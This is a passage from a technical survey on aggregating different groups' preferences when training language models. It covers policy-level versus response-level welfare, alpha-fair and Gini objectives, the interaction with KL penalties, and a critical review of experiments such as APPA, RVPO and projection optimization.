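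Policy-level aggregation requires less information about the groups' utilities than response-level aggregation. Rewards learned from comparisons include an unknown constant for each group and prompt. Response-level aggregation depends on all of these constants, but a group's average reward under a policy depends only on the average of that group's constants. The developer therefore has to set only one number per group.

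*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* works at the response level, while MaxMin-RLHF works at the policy level, where it compares the groups' average rewards.

### Fairness in each episode or on average

Researchers in reinforcement learning also disagree about whether to average before or after computing welfare. They usually study episodes, which are sequences of actions with a total reward for each user. Fan and colleagues maximize expected welfare, which is the average of the welfare of each episode. The alternative is to average each user's rewards over episodes and then compute the welfare of those averages. For any concave welfare function, the alternative gives a value at least as high. Fan and colleagues object that it can make a policy look fair when every episode is unfair. In their example, a policy that yields (1, 0) or (0, 1) with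 equal probability has a Nash welfare of 0.5 by the alternative method, although the Nash welfare of every episode is 0. They prefer a policy that always gives each user slightly less than 0.5.

Fan and colleagues' objective is harder to optimize. They prove that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the highest expected Nash welfare, even when the environment has no randomness. The proof treats the division of indivisible items as an episode in which the agent hands out one item at each step. The agent also has to remember past rewards. For example, an assistant that buys dessert for a household has to know whose favourite it bought last week. Fan and colleagues' algorithm therefore tracks the rewards so far and picks the action with the best estimated welfare for the whole episode. These problems don't make response-level training of a language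 model hard when an episode is a single response, because the combined reward can then be treated like any other reward.

*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* argues the opposite, that expected welfare cannot guarantee fairness because welfare is nonlinear, and that the right objective is the welfare of expected returns. But the method it proposes optimizes expected welfare, because it rewards each action with the resulting increase in Gini welfare, and these increases add up to the welfare of the finished episode. Its theorem equates expected welfare with the welfare of expected returns, but the two are not equal in general. With Gini weights of 2/3 and 1/3, for example, a coin flip between returns of (1, 0) and (0, 1) has an expected welfare of 1/3, while the welfare of its expected returns is 1/2. The method can still work well, since the objective it optimizes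 is a lower bound on the one it aims for.

The method leaves a trained policy unchanged and multiplies its action probabilities by a factor that favours higher welfare. In a simulation of two endangered species, the adjusted agents kept the rarer species at higher levels than agents trained on Gini welfare from the start. The method did less well in a simulation with four crops. Adjusting the PPO agent raised its total reward from 700 to 804, but raised the reward from its worst crop only from 0.01 to 0.03. A PPO agent trained directly on Gini welfare got 52 from its worst crop and 483 in total. The other two agents trained on Gini welfare did no better on the worst crop than the adjusted ones.

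### The gradient is a weighted sum

Policy-level training needs only a small change to standard methods. Let Uᵢ be group i's average reward under the current policy. By the chain rule, the gradient of the alpha-fair sum is

∇W = Σ Uᵢ^(−α) × ∇Uᵢ

Each ∇Uᵢ is the policy gradient for a model trained on group i's reward alone, and Uᵢ^(−α) is the group's marginal weight. The developer can sample responses, score them with every group's reward model, average each group's scores to estimate Uᵢ, and run a normal update on the weighted sum of the rewards. The weights change as the averages change. The weights are proportional to exp(−kUᵢ) for the exponential mean, and maximin gives all the weight to the worst-off group. *Joint Optimization of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Policy Gradient Based Algorithm* (2021) developed an early method of this kind for concave functions of several objectives.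 *TriAlign* (2026) applies the idea to language models by maximizing the logarithm of Nash welfare across social groups, with an implicit KL constraint.

In practice, the weights are estimates, which can bias them. Suppose a group's true average utility is 0.5, and a small batch of responses gives an estimate of 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. At α = 2 the correct weight is 4, but the estimated weight is 6.25 or 2.78, which averages 4.51. The group gets about 13 percent too much weight on average, even though the estimate of its utility is right on average. Larger batches reduce this bias but require more responses. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes an estimator that imitates very large batches while using few samples on average. It proves that the number of samples needed to come within ε of the best policy then grows roughly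 as 1/ε², which is the best possible rate.

### Raising α means choosing other weights

The gradient formula suggests that a welfare function only ever acts through group weights. For policy-level aggregation with a KL penalty, this is exactly true at the optimum. Let π* be the policy that maximizes

W(U₁, …, Uₙ) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

and let wᵢ be the marginal weights at π*. Then π* also maximizes Σ wᵢUᵢ − β × KL with these weights held fixed. To see why, suppose some other policy scored higher on this weighted objective. The weighted objective is concave, so a small step from π* towards the other policy would raise it. Both objectives have the same slope at π*, so the step would raise the original objective too, and π* would not have been the best policy. The argument needs W to be concave and the policy to be free to choose any probabilities. Where W has a kink, as maximin and Gini functions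 do, the slope is not unique, but some set of weights still works.

It follows that π* gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref × exp(Σ wᵢrᵢ/β). For example, a prompt might have two responses, which the reference policy gives equally often. The first is worth 0.9 to one group and 0.2 to the other, and the second is worth 0.5 to both. With β = 0.1, maximizing the sum of utilities gives the first response 73 percent of the time. Maximizing the sum of their logarithms (α = 1) gives it 30 percent of the time, which leaves the groups with average utilities of 0.62 and 0.41. At these averages, the marginal weights are 1/0.62 = 1.61 and 1/0.41 = 2.44. A utilitarian developer who used these weights from the start would get the same policy.

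So α adds no policies beyond those that weighted sums can reach. Siddique and colleagues state the corresponding result for Gini welfare without a KL penalty in their 2026 paper. Without the penalty, several policies can tie for the highest weighted sum. In the first example, equal weights make the responses (1, 0) and (0, 1) and every mixture of the two equally good, so an optimizer might return a policy that always serves group 1. The KL penalty removes such ties. Response-level aggregation, by contrast, can choose (0.4, 0.4), which no weighted sum of the two groups' utilities would pick.

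The advantage of α over fixed weights is that the developer doesn't have to know the right weights in advance. Fan and colleagues describe a delivery company that finds that its trained agent neglects some locations. Its engineers raise the weights for those locations, but the agent then neglects others. An inequality-averse objective would have raised the weights of the newly neglected locations automatically.

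### The KL penalty separates equivalent formulas

The alpha-fair sum and the power mean always rank two lists of utilities the same way, so they lead to the same policy when there is no KL penalty. A KL penalty generally makes the policies differ, because it is subtracted from the welfare score and the two scores have different scales. For the example with two responses, the table shows how often the best policy gives the first response, which has utilities (0.9, 0.2).

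| α | No penalty, either formula | Alpha-fair sum, β = 0.1 | Power mean, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 73% | 62% |
| 1 | 21% | 30% | 39% |
| 2 | 10% | 15% | 29% |
| 4 | 5% | 6% | 21% |

The power mean stays closer to the reference policy's 50 percent in every row. Replacing a welfare function W with an increasing function g(W) multiplies all the marginal weights by the slope of g, which has the same effect as dividing β by that slope. With the alpha-fair sum and utilities below 1, raising α also makes the weights larger, so the KL penalty matters less. If the utilities ran from 0 to 100 instead, raising α would make the weights smaller. At α = 2, all the scores would shrink by a factor of 100, and the policy would hardly move from the reference. A developer who compares α = 0 with α = 2 at the same β may therefore mistake the effect of a weaker or stronger penalty for an effect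 of inequality aversion.

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* gives two formulas for combining rewards, the exponential mean E_k and (1 − average of exp(−k rᵢ))/k. The second is an increasing function of E_k. The paper says the two formulas have the same optimal policy because the logarithm is increasing. This is correct if the policy can put all its probability on the best response to each prompt, but it fails under a KL penalty.

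To check this, let the policies A, B and C from the earlier sections be three responses to one prompt, with k = 5, β = 0.05 and a reference policy that produces each one a third of the time.

| Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential mean: score | 0.408 | 0.609 | 0.550 |
| Exponential mean: probability | 1% | 76% | 23% |
| Second formula: score | 0.174 | 0.191 | 0.187 |
| Second formula: probability | 27% | 38% | 35% |

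Both formulas rank B first, then C, then A, but the policy from the first almost never chooses A, while the policy from the second chooses it more than a quarter of the time. Lowering β for the second formula to about 0.003 would bring B back to 76 percent. The two policies would still differ slightly, because the gap between B and A is 3.4 times the gap between B and C under the first formula and 5 times under the second. At the response level, changing the formula therefore does more than change the effective strength of the penalty.

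Equivalent welfare formulas give the same best policy if the developer fixes the KL distance from the reference instead of β. The best policy under either formula has the highest welfare among all policies no further from the reference, because a policy with higher welfare and no greater KL distance would have scored higher on the objective. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) fixes the distance when comparing different weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, by setting a target KL of 0.1 and adjusting β during training to meet it. Halpern and colleagues describe a similar benchmark in theoretical work, where the fair comparison for a regularized policy is the best policy that moves no further from the reference.

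A developer who prefers to keep β fixed should at least use a welfare function whose marginal weights add up to 1. The exponential mean has this property at every k, as do Gini functions with weights scaled to 1. With these functions, β is always the gain for everyone that would justify one unit of KL. The power mean's marginal weights add up to something close to 1 when utilities are not too unequal. The alpha-fair sum lacks this property, so its weights need rescaling before results at different values of α can be meaningfully compared.

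### Projection onto a target set

In *Projection Optimization*, Xiong and Singh (2025) use the link between power means and weighted sums to avoid retraining a model for every choice of parameters. They mostly combine criteria, such as harmlessness and humour, rather than groups of people, but the same mathematics applies to groups. They also subtract the KL penalty from each utility before combining the utilities. Every increasing function of the welfare score then has the same best policy at the same β, which settles the problem of equivalent formulas.

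Their method starts with a target set, which contains every list of non-negative utilities whose weighted power mean is at least some number c. The set is convex for every p up to 1. The aim is a policy whose utilities are as close to the set as possible. In each round, the algorithm

1. finds the best policy for a weighted sum of the rewards,
2. computes the average utilities of the policies found so far,
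3. finds the nearest point in the target set, and
4. uses the direction from the average to that point as the weights for the next round.

For example, if the utilities are (0.9, 0.2) and the target is a minimum of 0.5, the nearest point is (0.9, 0.5), and all the weight goes to the second criterion. When p = 1 and c is out of reach, the direction never changes, and the method reduces to an ordinary weighted sum. For other values of p, the direction at the nearest point is proportional to the marginal weights there, so the rounds in effect search for the supporting weights. Xiong and Singh prove that the distance to the target approaches the lowest possible value as the data and the number of rounds grow.

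The choice of c matters because a list closer to the target can have lower welfare. Suppose the target is a minimum of 1. Then (0.9, 0.2) is at a distance of 0.81 and (0.3, 0.3) is at 0.99, so the method selects the first list even though its minimum is lower. Xiong and Singh show that this problem is small if c is close to the highest minimum that any policy can reach, but a developer does not usually know that number beforehand.

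The practical version of the method needs one trained policy per criterion and no further training. Each such policy is proportional to π_ref × exp(rᵢ/β). Multiplying the policies together, each raised to the power of its weight, therefore gives the best policy for the weighted sum of rewards when the weights add up to 1. An existing method, MOD, applies this rule while the model generates text. Xiong and Singh ran seven rounds with LLaMA2-7B and estimated the utilities from 100 samples per round. The table gives their results for harmlessness and helpfulness at p = 0.5 (α = 0.5), as distances to the target set, where lower is better. "Averaged models" means averaging the parameters of the separately trained models, and "clipped rewards" means training directly on the power mean of the rewards, with negative rewards set to zero.

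| Weights (harmless / helpful) | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.3 / 0.7 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.9 / 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 0.229 | 0.051 | 0.015 | 0.067 | 0.184 |
| MOD | 0.808 | 0.079 | 0.103 | 0.800 | 1.137 |
| Averaged models | 0.971 | 0.666 | 0.078 | 0.707 | 1.153 |
| Clipped rewards | 0.555 | 1.459 | 1.314 | 1.004 | 1.526 |

Projection did best at every setting here. For harmlessness and humour its lead was smaller, and MOD was slightly ahead at one setting (0.572 against 0.578). Projection should have some advantage, since the averaged models and MOD aim at a weighted sum rather than the target set.

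Clipping was the worst method in nine of the ten settings, with distances of 1.8 to 2.4 for harmlessness and humour. Xiong and Singh suspect this is because a clipped reward has no gradient. But the comparison also changes the level at which rewards are combined. The clipped method combines them for each response, while the distance depends on averages over the policy, and the two levels can favour different policies even when every reward is positive.

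Xiong and Singh report that their projection method outperforms MaxMin-RLHF at p = −∞ (maximin), but their results support this for only one of two pairs of criteria. For harmlessness and helpfulness, projection reached (0.034, 0.497) and MaxMin-RLHF (−0.135, 0.393), so projection had the higher minimum. For harmlessness and humour, projection reached (1.097, 1.297) and MaxMin-RLHF (1.530, 1.146), so MaxMin-RLHF had the higher minimum. It was also closer overall to the target, which was 1.5 for each criterion. Projection's main advantage at this end of the range is that changing the parameter takes almost no computation, whereas MaxMin-RLHF requires a new training run.

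### Training for Gini welfare and leximin

For Gini welfare, the gradient is even simpler than for power means. The developer ranks the groups by estimated utility, multiplies each group's ordinary gradient by the Gini weight for its rank, and adds up the results. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020) built this into two policy-gradient algorithms, PPO and A2C, in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*. They also adapted DQN, which learns the value of each action instead of a policy. This version predicts a separate value for every user and picks the action with the highest Gini welfare. They note that it optimizes expected welfare, which is only a lower bound on their intended objective.

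They tested the algorithms on the two endangered species, a traffic light with four directions and a data centre with 16 hosts, using weights that halve from one rank to the next (δ = 0.5). In all three, the agents trained on Gini welfare scored higher on it than their standard counterparts but had somewhat lower averages over users, as expected. The DQN version did well on the species problem but worse than the policy-gradient methods on traffic, perhaps because it cannot learn to randomize, and a randomized policy can be fairer than any deterministic one.

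Memory helps agents that act deterministically or that aim for fairness within each episode rather than in expected returns. The 2026 paper by Siddique and colleagues gives an example in which two users have so far received 10 and 0, and the agent can add either (0, 10) or (5, 5). With Gini weights of 0.8 for the worse-off user and 0.2 for the other, an agent that ignores the past prefers (5, 5), which scores 5 against 2. But adding (0, 10) gives the users' totals a higher welfare, 10 against 7. The paper concludes that policies with a memory are fairer, and in its three test problems the versions that tracked past rewards reached higher Gini welfare than the version that didn't. The 2020 paper, however, proves that for the welfare of expected returns, some policy without a memory is always optimal if it may randomize.

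Leximin has no marginal weights to put into a gradient, but a developer can train for it in stages. The first stage maximizes the lowest group utility, t. The second keeps every group at t or above, finds the groups whose utility cannot exceed t under that constraint, and maximizes the lowest utility among the rest. Later stages repeat this. Each stage fixes the utility of at least one group, because if every group could rise above t under some policy that keeps the others at t or above, an even mixture of those policies would lift all the groups above t, and t would not be the highest possible minimum. The procedure therefore takes at most n stages for n groups.

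In practice, each constraint becomes an extra weight on the group, which training increases whenever the group falls below its required level. Because estimated utilities fluctuate, the developer has to allow some slack, which weakens leximin's strict priority. If the worst-off group's utility may drop by 0.01, the second stage will lower it by that much whenever doing so helps the next group at all. The developer also has to limit the KL distance in the same way at every stage, or later stages could gain just by moving further from the reference.

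### Hedging and asking the user

Besides choosing a compromise response, a chatbot can ask the user what she wants. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) studies how inequality aversion changes both decisions. In its model, a user has n yes-or-no preferences about a response, such as whether an email should open with a greeting. Users come from two clusters with opposite tastes, and each preference differs from the cluster's usual one with a fixed probability, the noise rate. The chatbot may ask about k of the preferences and has to guess the others. The user's utility is n − k − B, where B is the number of wrong guesses, so a question lowers utility by as much as a wrong guess. Welfare is the average of the alpha-fair score over users' actual utilities, the approach Fan and colleagues favor.

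At α = 0, the best response follows the tastes of the user's most likely cluster in everything. At higher α, the best response can be a compromise between the clusters. Suppose there are ten preferences and no noise, 80 percent of users belong to the first cluster, and the chatbot can't ask questions. The best response then follows the minority's taste on none of the ten preferences at α = 0, two at α = 1, three at α = 2 and five as α goes to infinity. Randomizing between responses cannot help, unlike under policy-level maximin in the first example, because welfare here depends on what each user actually receives.

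Inequality aversion can also make it worthwhile for the chatbot to ask a question. Suppose 95 percent of users belong to the first cluster, again with ten preferences and no noise. Without a question, the chatbot can give the majority 10 and the minority 0, for an average of 9.5. Asking one question reveals a user's cluster and gives everyone 9. A utilitarian chatbot would not ask, but asking is better when α exceeds about 0.51.

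With noise, the number of questions can rise with α and then fall to zero. Noise makes any combination of preferences possible, so some user may disagree with every guess and get zero utility. Asking all n questions doesn't help, since it leaves everybody with zero. At the maximin end, Park, Donahue and Raghavan look for the response that leaves the fewest users with zero utility. If the chatbot has already asked some questions, this response is the exact opposite of what the least likely user would want. This part of the result depends heavily on the zero point, as results with power means usually do.

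This result also depends on the assumption that a question lowers utility as much as a wrong guess. A second test used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The chatbot had to guess each person's two favorite kinds, and a question lowered utility only 0.3 times as much as a wrong guess. The best number of questions was four at α = 0, nine at α = 5 and all ten at α = 10. Asking all ten leaves each person with a utility of 7, so the number of questions no longer falls at high α. The chatbot in this test always filled in the most likely answers and never hedged, which probably made questions look more valuable than they would be for a chatbot that could also hedge.

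## What have experiments with language models found?

Most experiments with language models compare only the two ends of the range, the average and the minimum, sometimes alongside a new rule. They therefore show more about the weaknesses of the extremes than about which intermediate value works best.

### Countries as groups

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) trained Google's two-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B on questions from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys, treating each country as a group. The training is federated, so each country's data stay with that country. A central server sends the model's answers to every country, where a small prediction model scores them against the answers people there would probably give. Only the scores go back to the server, which combines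 them for each answer and updates the model with PPO.

They compared the average, the minimum, the maximum and an adaptive rule that gives more weight to countries with low past scores. In one task, the model predicted what share of people would choose each option, and in the other it ranked the options by popularity. The table shows the ranking results with a Borda score as the reward, which gives credit for each option in its correct place and more for the top places.

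| Rule | Average over countries | Worst-off country |
|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 |

Of the four rules, training on the minimum produced the lowest worst-country score, and plain averaging produced the highest. Srewa and colleagues say in their discussion that the adaptive rule had the best worst-country score, 0.61, but in their results that number is the rule's average. The four worst-country scores differ by only 0.03. They report one number per setting, with no measure of variation between runs, so the order may be due to chance.

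The rules differed even less on the prediction task. With cosine similarity as the reward, all four rules produced predictions with the same average distance from the countries' answers. The adaptive rule could hardly have differed from averaging, because it switches to an average whenever a fairness index reaches 0.9, and the model already scored 0.97 before PPO.

Two of the other rewards in this task are distances, for which lower is better, but the minimum rule is defined the same way for all rewards. Taken literally, the rule selects the smallest distance, which belongs to the country that the model serves best, so the results for these rewards are hard to interpret.

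### APPA: more models and US groups

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki continued this work a few months later in *APPA* (2026), testing the models Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-0.6B. They added OpinionQA, a set of US survey questions with groups defined by party, religion, education, income and other traits. They also subtracted the distances from 1, so that higher is always better. They compared APPA, a revised version of the adaptive rule, with the average and the minimum. Each cell below gives the average over groups, then the score of the worst-off group.

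| Task | Model | Average rule | Minimum rule | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, countries | Gemma | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
| | Llama | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| | Qwen | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.824 / 0.809 |
| Prediction, US groups | Gemma | 0.860 / 0.823 | 0.858 / 0.828 | 0.872 / 0.842 |
| | Llama | 0.859 / 0.824 | 0.856 / 0.811 | 0.872 / 0.841 |
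| Ranking, countries | Gemma | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| | Llama | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| | Qwen | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| Ranking, US groups | Gemma | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| | Llama | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| | Qwen | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

APPA had the highest worst-group score in nine of these eleven rows. The minimum rule scored highest in the other two, where Llama and Qwen did the ranking for US groups. The minimum rule also had a higher average than APPA when Qwen predicted the answers of US groups (0.823 against 0.780), and Srewa and colleagues attribute this to the model's small size.

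APPA's headline result is a gain of up to 28 percent for the worst-off group compared with averaging. This comes from Gemma's rankings for countries, where the worst-off group scored 0.461 under APPA and 0.359 under averaging. The original Gemma model had scored 0.434, but an initial round of fine-tuning on each question's most common answer lowered this to 0.329. APPA's gain over the original model is 6 percent. For US groups, the worst-off group's ranking score was lower after PPO than before it under every rule, for both Gemma (0.318 before) and Qwen (0.239 before).

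The comparison between the average and the minimum is less one-sided than in the 2025 study. The minimum rule gave the worst-off group a higher score than averaging did in all six ranking rows, but in only one of the four prediction rows for Gemma and Llama. In the other three, it fell short by at most 0.013. Neither study has repeated runs from which to judge such small differences.

### How APPA weights the groups

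For each response, APPA combines the groups' rewards r_g into

log(average of exp(c_g × r_g))

where the weights c_g are positive and add up to 1. The exponential mean has −k in place of c_g, and the change of sign matters. With two groups and equal weights of 0.5, APPA's formula gives rewards of (1, 0) a score of 0.28 and rewards of (0.5, 0.5) a score of only 0.25. It therefore favours inequality when the weights are equal, and violates the Pigou-Dalton principle.

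Only the weights c_g help lagging groups. The server keeps a moving average h_g of each group's past rewards and sets c_g in proportion to exp(−h_g/0.1). A group whose average is 0.1 lower than another's gets 2.7 times the weight, and one whose average is 0.3 lower gets 20 times.

APPA is therefore not a point on the range from the sum to the minimum, but it is similar to one, the exponential mean at k = 10. Since h_g estimates a group's average reward U, APPA's weights are roughly the exponential mean's policy-level weights, exp(−kU). When no single weight is large, the exponential in APPA's formula has little effect, and the two rules should behave much alike.

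Srewa and colleagues claim that no single fixed parameter can give more weight to lagging groups, although the exponential mean does so at every k above 0. They also claim that APPA improves on fixed-parameter rules, but the only ones they ran in both studies were the average (k = 0), the minimum (k = ∞) and, in 2025, the maximum (k = −∞). A run with k = 10 at the policy level would test whether APPA's advantage comes from its particular design or from moderate inequality aversion, which a much simpler rule could provide.

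Both studies measure fairness by 1/(1 + CV²), which equals Jain's index. CV is the standard deviation of the groups' rewards divided by their mean. The studies compute the index for each question and average the results. The index is lenient. If half the groups get 0.5 and the other half get 1, the index is exactly 0.9, so the 2025 rule would count this outcome as fair and switch to averaging. APPA's threshold of 0.99 still allows half the groups to get 0.74 and the other half 0.90.

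The reported index values are also puzzling. In the prediction task for countries, the index is 0.030 lower under averaging than under the minimum for both Gemma and Llama, on each of three measures of accuracy. Yet the gap between the average score and the worst-off country's score is almost the same under the two rules. The worst-group scores are probably a better guide than the index.

### RVPO: a soft minimum over criteria

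The best evidence on intermediate values comes from experiments that combine criteria for a good answer instead of groups of people. In *RVPO*, Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters to answer medical questions. Each question has 5 to 17 criteria, and GPT-4o-mini judges whether a response meets each one. The model writes 16 responses to each question. RVPO standardizes the scores on each criterion across these responses to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then combines each response's scores with the exponential mean.

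At k = 0 this is plain averaging, an existing method called GDPO, and as k goes to infinity it becomes the lowest standardized score. For their main version, the three Apple researchers raised k from 0.5 to 2 during training. They evaluated the models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions with detailed grading criteria. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs.

| Model size | Checkpoint | Average | Soft minimum | Hard minimum |
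|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Best | 0.178 ± 0.011 | 0.180 ± 0.005 | 0.180 ± 0.008 |
| | Final | 0.111 ± 0.036 | 0.154 ± 0.020 | 0.136 ± 0.012 |
| 7B | Best | 0.192 ± 0.006 | 0.214 ± 0.010 | 0.190 ± 0.013 |
| | Final | 0.022 ± 0.026 | 0.152 ± 0.040 | 0.041 ± 0.070 |
| 14B | Best | 0.207 ± 0.032 | 0.254 ± 0.017 | 0.243 ± 0.005 |
| | Final | 0.042 ± 0.084 | 0.217 ± 0.044 | 0.157 ± 0.077 |

Every method got worse late in training, but the soft minimum declined the least. It clearly beats averaging at 7 and 14 billion parameters, but it clearly beats the hard minimum only at 7 billion, the size at which Montero and colleagues chose the schedule for k. At 14 billion, the best scores of the soft and hard minimum differ by 0.011, about 1.4 standard errors. Each best score comes from the checkpoint that scored highest on HealthBench itself, so all the best scores are somewhat optimistic.

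Some indirect evidence suggests that a soft minimum raises the lowest criterion. The table doesn't show this directly because HealthBench scores measure overall quality. With averaging, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.1 percent for communication and 12.3 percent for completeness, its weakest area. In single runs at that size, the soft minimum improved completeness, accuracy and awareness of context, but lowered the scores for communication and following instructions.

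A second experiment, on calling software tools, found no such benefit. It used only two rewards, one for correct calls and one for correct format. The soft minimum helped the model learn the format faster, but accuracy on a standard benchmark was about the same as with averaging. The smaller model scored 71.9 percent with both methods, and the larger one scored 80.4 percent with the soft minimum and 80.7 percent with averaging.

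**Choosing k.** Montero and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter model once for each of several constant values of k.

| k | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 0.198 | 0.026 |
| 0.25 | 0.207 | 0.129 |
| 0.5 | 0.171 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 0.194 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 0.241 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 0.202 | 0.010 |
| ∞ (hard minimum) | 0.191 | 0.000 |

The best scores peak at k = 5, but the final scores follow no clear pattern. Raising k from 0.5 to 2 gave a best score of 0.230 and a final score of 0.204, and the researchers chose this schedule for its high final score. Over five new runs, those scores averaged only 0.214 and 0.152, so the first run was partly lucky. Raising k from 1 to 2 gave a best score of 0.143 and a final score of 0.000. The two schedules are so similar that variation between runs probably accounts for much of the 0.2 difference in final score. The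 sweep suggests that values between the extremes can do better than either, but it can't show which value is best.

The hard minimum in this experiment differs from maximin because each criterion's scores are standardized across the 16 responses. If 15 responses meet a criterion, the one that fails it gets a standardized score of about −3.9. If only one response meets it, the 15 failures each get about −0.26. If none does, all 16 get 0. RVPO therefore reacts most strongly to failures that are rare among the responses, rather than to the criterion on which the model is weakest. This fits Montero and colleagues' measurements from runs with 3 billion parameters, where the weakest criterion got 1.01 times an equal share of the weight under the soft minimum and 0.92 times under the hard minimum.

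If a developer applied the same method to groups, a group that every response served equally badly would have no influence. Weighting groups by size before standardizing would also have no effect, because standardizing removes any constant multiplier. Montero and colleagues make this point about the weights on criteria that the rubric marks as essential or optional.

To test how the rules handle an unreliable judge, the researchers replaced the judge's verdicts on the weakest criterion with random 50/50 verdicts. The criterion's weight rose to 1.19 times an equal share under the soft minimum and 2.10 times under the hard minimum, probably because the random criterion often has the lowest score. It gives about half the responses a standardized score near −1, while a criterion that all the responses meet gives them all 0.

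Neither rule has a way to detect that the judge is unreliable, but the soft minimum limits how much weight the bad scores get. HealthBench scores changed by no more than 0.008 in any of the noise tests. The experiment therefore shows that noisy scores gain weight under the hard minimum, but not that this harms the finished model.

### Why training on the minimum can lower the minimum

Maximin maximizes the minimum utility, so no other rule could produce a higher minimum if utilities were exact and optimization were perfect. But actual training uses a limited number of responses and imperfect scores.

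One problem with training on the minimum reward across groups is that the signal can be sparse. Suppose ten groups each accept half of all responses, independently, and a group's reward is 1 if it accepts and 0 if not. The minimum is then 1 for only one response in 1,024. If the model writes 16 responses to each prompt, all of them have a minimum of 0 for 98 percent of prompts, so training gets no signal about which ones are better. The average reward almost always varies among the 16 responses. Graded rewards reduce the problem, but the minimum still doesn't rise when only groups other than the worst-off improve, even if those improvements might have helped the worst-off group later.

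Noise makes this worse, since the group that training targets may look worst-off only because of an error in its estimate.

Training on the minimum can also keep switching its target between groups. Suppose two groups both start at 0.50, and each update raises the targeted group by 0.03 and lowers the other by 0.02. Training on the minimum gives (0.53, 0.48), then (0.51, 0.51), then (0.54, 0.49). With equal weights, both groups would be at 0.515 after three updates, so the minimum would be 0.025 higher. Smaller updates reduce the swings but slow training. A soft minimum avoids most of the switching because it gives similar weights to groups with similar utilities. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a similar softness parameter as a trade-off between bias and variance, in which a softer rule gives a steadier training signal but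 optimizes a slightly different target.

Some evidence for these explanations comes from other kinds of training. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the groups are sets of mathematics problems. After ordinary training, the model solved 33.9 percent of the problems in its worst group on the first attempt. A method that shifted weight to the worst groups raised this to 37.7 percent, but it concentrated the weight on about 12 groups. A version with smoothed estimates spread the weight over about 24 groups and reached 39.6 percent. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* reports that teams of learning agents performed much worse at α above 1, because the objective then depends on the worst learners and the gradients become volatile. Limiting the size of each update partly solved the problem.

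These results favour softer or better-smoothed versions of the minimum, but they don't show that averaging is better for the worst-off. In an image classification test in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026), training on the worst group raised that group's accuracy from 76.6 percent with ordinary training to 79.7 percent. Accuracy rose even though the method had to target the worst group present when a batch contained no examples from the group that was worst-off overall.

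Another explanation for the two federated studies' results is that averaging can produce a higher worst-group score than taking the minimum, even if training works perfectly. The studies take the minimum for each response, but the worst-group score they report is the lowest of the groups' averages over many questions. In the earlier example with responses worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), the response-level minimum gives each group 0.4, while averaging can lead to an even mixture of the first two responses, which gives each group 0.5. APPA may benefit from this difference because its weights depend on group averages.

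Neither federated study measured how often the worst-off group changed during training or tested whether larger batches helped the minimum rule. Their results are compatible with all of these explanations.

### What a proper sweep would need

A more recent experiment varied α itself, but only in deciding whose feedback to collect. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) started with thousands of comparisons between responses, each labeled with a model's guess about which response a simulated user would prefer. They replaced 20 percent of the guesses with the true answers, choosing which ones to replace by maximizing an alpha-fair sum of the users' utilities. A user's utility was the accuracy of the resulting labels for that user. They then trained Qwen3-4B on the labels with DPO.

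Raising α from 0 to 6 improved the labels of the worst-off tenth of users by only 0.08 to 0.29 percentage points. Giving a chosen group twice the weight of everyone else improved that group's labels by 9 to 10 points. Ding and colleagues then compared trained models for four combinations of α and group weight on two of the datasets, and each measure of how well the models predicted users' preferences varied by at most 0.13 points.

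α had little effect because the worst-off users' utilities were already close to the average. In one dataset, average utility was 0.82 before any replacements, and the worst-off tenth had 0.77. The formula also adds 0.5 to every utility, which brings the ratio between these two values closer to 1. At α = 6, a small gain for someone in the worst-off tenth therefore counts only about 25 percent more than the same gain for an average user. If the utilities were 0.2 and 0.9 and the formula added no constant, the worse-off user's gain would count more than 8,000 times as much.

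A sweep over α is therefore useful only if the groups' preferences conflict enough for the choice of rule to matter. A developer could check this beforehand by training one policy for each group and measuring how well each policy serves the other groups. The scores would also help the developer choose values of α near the points where the best policy is likely to change.

The runs should use one formula throughout, state the zero and unit of the utilities, and apply the welfare function at the same level in training and evaluation. They should also end at the same KL distance from the reference policy. High values of α may need larger batches or smaller updates, so each value should get the same amount of tuning.

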